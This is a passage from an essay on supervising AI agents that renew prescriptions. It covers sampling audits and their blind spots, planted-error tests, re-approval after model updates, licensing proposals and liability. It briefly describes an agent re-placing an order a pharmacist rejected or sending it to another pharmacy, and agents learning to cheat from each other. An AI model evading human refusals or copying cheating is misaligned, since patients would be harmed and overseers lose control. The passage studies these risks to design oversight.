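The log also makes it possible to stop an agent automatically when its behaviour changes. If an agent normally refers 28% of requests to a doctor and the share drops to 10% one afternoon, the software can stop sending renewals until someone finds out why. A ward manager would be unlikely to notice a similar change in a nurse's habits within a day.

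### What a sampling audit can find

Many plans for AI agents rely on people to review a sample of decisions afterwards, much like the chart quotas for physician assistants. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's 2,000 monthly renewals are harmful, or about ten patients. If a doctor reviews a random 5%, or 100 renewals, the chance that she sees at least one harmful renewal is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

If she recognizes only half of the harmful renewals she reads, her chance of finding one falls to 22% a month. She would need a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 120 harmful renewals would go out in that time. A clean sample is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the rate of harm doubled to 1%, the next month's sample would still have a 37% chance of containing no harmful renewals.

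#### Looking where the risk is

The hospital can learn much more from the same 100 reviews if it knows which patients are most at risk. Say 200 of the renewals are for people who take a blood thinner, report a new illness or lack a recent blood test, and this group accounts for eight of the ten harmful renewals. The table compares four ways to use doctors' time, assuming each review takes three minutes and doctors recognize half of the harmful renewals.

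| Plan | Doctors' time per month | Chance of reviewing at least one harmful renewal | Harmful renewals stopped before they go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random, afterwards | 5 hours | 39% | 0 |
| 100 from the risky group, afterwards | 5 hours | 98% | 0 |
| All 200 in the risky group, beforehand | 10 hours | Over 99% | 4 of 10 |
| All 2,000, beforehand | 100 hours | Over 99% | 5 of 10 |

Reviewing only the risky group beforehand stops 80% as many harmful renewals as reviewing everything, and takes a tenth of the time. The real advantage might be larger, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Reviewing afterwards can still help, because a doctor who finds a bad 90-day renewal can phone the patient.

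This plan depends on the hospital being right about who is at risk, so the hospital should also review a random sample of the other renewals. If a new fault affected 5% of them, a sample of 20 each month would have a 64% chance of including at least one affected renewal.

#### Planting errors

A hospital can plant errors to measure how many the reviewers miss, which no sample of real cases shows. It replaces the recommendations in some real cases with wrong ones and mixes these cases in with the others. Airports test their staff in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

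If doctors reject 30 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 60% of errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The hospital can use this figure to correct its audit. If the doctors find three harmful renewals among 600 real ones, there were probably about five, so the rate of harmful renewals is closer to 0.8% than 0.5%.

The planted errors must resemble mistakes that the agent makes. A tenfold overdose is easy to spot, so planting one would make the reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, doctors will also be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. But with only five planted errors in each monthly sample of 100, it would take ten months to collect 50. The software also has to stop a planted renewal from reaching a pharmacy if a doctor approves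 it.

#### Following every patient

Because an agent logs every action, a hospital can also link each action to what happened next. A patient who gets potassium has another blood test anyway, so software can flag everyone whose next result is too high. In a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April, doctors proposed regular meetings to review the outcomes, including delayed ones, of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. Covering all patients is a good idea, but no meeting could discuss 2,000 renewals, so software would have to select the bad outcomes. It would still miss many harms from renewals, because these harms may appear months later at a different hospital.

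### Expiry and software updates

A standing order can usually run for a year because the guidelines and the nurses change little in that time. An agent can change overnight if its maker adjusts it to refer fewer cases or replaces the language model inside it. The 250 clean cases then come from a program the hospital no longer uses, so the 1.2% bound doesn't apply to the new one.

Approval for an agent should therefore end on a set date or when an update could affect its decisions, whichever comes first. Software can enforce this more strictly than a hospital can enforce the expiry of a paper order. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes digital credentials that tie an agent to a responsible person, expire at a set time, and can be cancelled earlier. When a credential lapses, the hospital needs doctors ready to take over, because patients still need their drugs.

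Gathering the evidence again doesn't take long. At 2,000 renewals a month, 250 cases arrive in less than four days, and doctors can review them in about 12.5 hours. The hospital can also run the new version on old cases and compare its decisions with the old version's. If the two disagree on 150 of 10,000 past renewals, doctors need to read only those 150. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. It also fails if the new version would have asked the patient a different question, because the old record doesn't contain the answer. Doctors therefore still have to review some new cases.

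Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer that wants to update the AI in a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

These plans commit a company to its tests before it knows the results, which Utah's agreement with Doctronic did not do. They work best for predictable changes, such as retraining a program that reads scans on images from a new scanner. A new language model could change how an agent handles cases that nobody thought to list, so a plan that allowed any "model upgrades" would remove most of the control. A hospital could use the same procedure for small corrections and go back to reviewing every renewal beforehand when the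 model changes.

Doctors also use prescription expiry dates to bring patients in for checkups, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out. An agent could renew every drug correctly and still cause a patient to miss the appointment at which a doctor would have found another problem. This is a good reason to limit the number of renewals in a row.

### The right to refuse

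A nurse can refuse to carry out an order that she thinks is dangerous. She can recognize the danger because she is trained and can see the patient, and she has a reason to object because she may have to answer for the harm. This check still works when an AI agent places the order, as long as a nurse or pharmacist carries it out, but it is lost if a machine dispenses the drug because no person is there to refuse.

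After a pharmacist rejects an order, the software should also block any repeat until a doctor has looked at the case. Otherwise, an agent could place the order again a minute later or send it to another pharmacy. Staff need enough time to consider each order, and refusals shouldn't count against them the way departures from the software's projections counted against naviHealth's case managers.

Agents receive orders as well as give them, and a hospital might want an agent to refuse a doctor's bad order. Software has an advantage over staff because fear of a senior colleague doesn't affect it. But its maker decides how readily it refuses, and may adjust this to please customers. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other, as Vaid's experiments on cheating showed. A hospital can test how reliably an agent refuses bad orders by giving it 1,000 of them and counting how many it carries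 out.

### Frameworks for adjusting authority

Most clinical checks leave a person's authority unchanged until somebody reviews it. Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the simple rules agents now use to divide and hand over work can't adapt to changing conditions or cope with unexpected failures. They propose a framework that treats delegation as a series of decisions about who gets a task, what authority goes with it, what the limits are, and how the parties can come to trust each other. Both people and AI agents can delegate tasks or receive them.

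Much of the framework resembles the five rights of nursing delegation, which also require a suitable person and clear instructions. The main difference is that the framework includes the transfer of accountability, in networks where tasks may be delegated many times, whereas a nurse who delegates a task stays accountable for the patient. The nursing rule seems safer for a hospital, because if one agent could pass accountability to another, a patient might be left with only software accountable for their care.

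Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, offers a more mathematical approach. An organization combines the AI's recommendation with one from a reference process that it has validated independently:

action taken = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × reference recommendation

The weight w is between 0 and 1. It rises as evidence that the AI is reliable accumulates and falls as the risk grows. The AI's stated confidence doesn't raise w, which is sensible because a model can be confident and wrong.

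Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations and also tested it on historical market data. In the simulations, the adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that quickly moved back towards the reference did best. The comparison favoured the adaptive policy, because all the policies were scored on the objective that it was designed to maximize.

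A hospital can't use the formula as it stands. If the protocol gives 40 milliequivalents of potassium, the AI recommends 60 and w is 0.25, the patient gets 45, which may be reasonable. But if the AI recommends none because the patient's kidneys are failing, the formula gives 30, a dose that neither source recommends. The formula also doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to renew a prescription. A hospital could instead vary which patients the agent may handle alone.

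Adaptive weights also need quick feedback. Market prices arrive every day, but a monthly audit of 100 renewals may well contain no harmful ones. The weight would then change slowly, or mostly by chance.

### Licences and privileges for AI

A professional licence deters carelessness because its holder spent years earning it and can lose it. Software has no career to protect, although its maker has a business to protect. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether regulators should license clinical AI anyway. They note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, and that language models are difficult to regulate this way. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would allow AI to prescribe without human sign-off.

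*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute Penn LDI, describes a proposal that includes "digital boards" that could put an AI system on probation, require corrections, or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for riskier functions. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy.

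Suspending an AI system's licence would stop every copy at once, whereas suspending one nurse leaves others with the same bad habit still working. A board might therefore hesitate to suspend a system that 100,000 patients relied on for their prescriptions. A company could also withdraw a model facing discipline and release a similar one under another name, so the disciplinary record would have to follow the company.

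*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial about the proposal, describes difficulties such as defining who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise. The shortage of expertise looks serious, since Georgia's medical board can't keep up with complaints about human doctors.

Hospital privileges may be a better model for AI agents than a licence. A hospital could let an agent renew statins in two clinics, check the results in its own patients, and withdraw permission the same day it finds a problem, without deciding whether software can be a practitioner. Small hospitals would have to pool their results, because they see too few cases to judge an agent on their own.

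According to Vaidya's *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026), the AMA's October 2026 framework sets out four questions, which cover what tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. A footnote quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the AMA means authorization for a defined clinical role, "not licensure to practice medicine".

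The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license the company that provides the AI. Its model bill, described in *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), regulates the service instead of the code and requires insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover. The insurance requirement is good because it would make an injured patient more likely to receive compensation. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill this year, but neither state passed one.

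Other parts of the bill are much weaker than the clinical checks they would replace. Under the September version, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, a new company would get a two-year provisional licence. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would receive the licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. Yet CMS doesn't let hospitals count a doctor's silence as a signature. An advisory board would also need a two-thirds majority to approve any rule that materially restricted what an AI provider could do, while in a hospital the head of nursing, acting alone, can block a standing order.

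### Graduated autonomy or a person who answers

Some doctors would treat an AI agent like a trainee. A trainee works first with a supervisor in the room, then with one available by telephone, and eventually alone. The same trainee can be at different stages for different tasks. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, argues for giving AI as much autonomy as the evidence and safeguards justify. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter support licensing, particularly for systems that plan and act without supervision.

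Clinical delegation is a useful comparison because it ties permission to a specific task. But supervisors also rely on abilities they never formally test. A trainee who manages pneumonia well can usually tell when a patient has something else, and calls for help. An agent's success with pneumonia is weaker evidence that it would do the same.

More autonomy doesn't reliably improve results. Trumpler and colleagues simulated a beer supply chain run by AI agents and found only a weak link between autonomy and costs. Companies near the brewery did better with more autonomous agents, while those near the customer did worse. A beer supply chain is very different from medicine, but the finding is a reason to test an agent in the position it will occupy.

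Others hold that only a person can have clinical authority. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates told its leaders to seek laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI can't hold a physician's licence, which it discusses in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by the union AFT, nurses and physicians object that the Cicero bill would weaken protections for patients. These groups have jobs to defend and AI companies would profit from the bill, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

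Azra Bihorac argues in the Nonalgorithmic article that a board can examine a doctor, ask her to explain a choice and discipline her. Under the Cicero bill, a company holds the licence, software makes the decision, and the company's medical director has no automatic professional liability for that decision. A fine may change the company's behaviour, but nobody can explain to the patient why the software chose a particular drug.

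The weakness of this argument is that the person who answers for a decision today often knows nothing about it. A doctor who signed 30 charts without reading them would have to read them before explaining them. If the law required a doctor's name on every AI renewal, doctors would probably sign more decisions they hadn't read.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether someone must answer for each decision or only for letting the agent decide. Standing orders in medicine partly fit the second position, because the people who approve them answer for the rule. But the nurse also answers for applying the rule to the patient, and an agent can't take on that responsibility.

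A hospital could reduce the gap in accountability by making one named doctor responsible for the agent's overall work. She would need the authority to stop the agent and paid time to read its audits, and she would be liable if she ignored a warning in them. She might be unable to explain a particular prescription renewal, but a board could ask her why she let the agent continue after its third similar mistake.

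A physician who uses clinical AI shouldn't carry all of the liability, since she doesn't write the software. In its October brief, the AMA divides responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for the design, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for the judgments they can meaningfully make. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the association also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a hospital cover a vendor's losses. A vendor with such a clause has less reason to test an update carefully. In 2026, many states introduced bills on liability for harm from AI, but none had passed when Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) appeared, so much of the liability still depends on contracts between hospitals and vendors.
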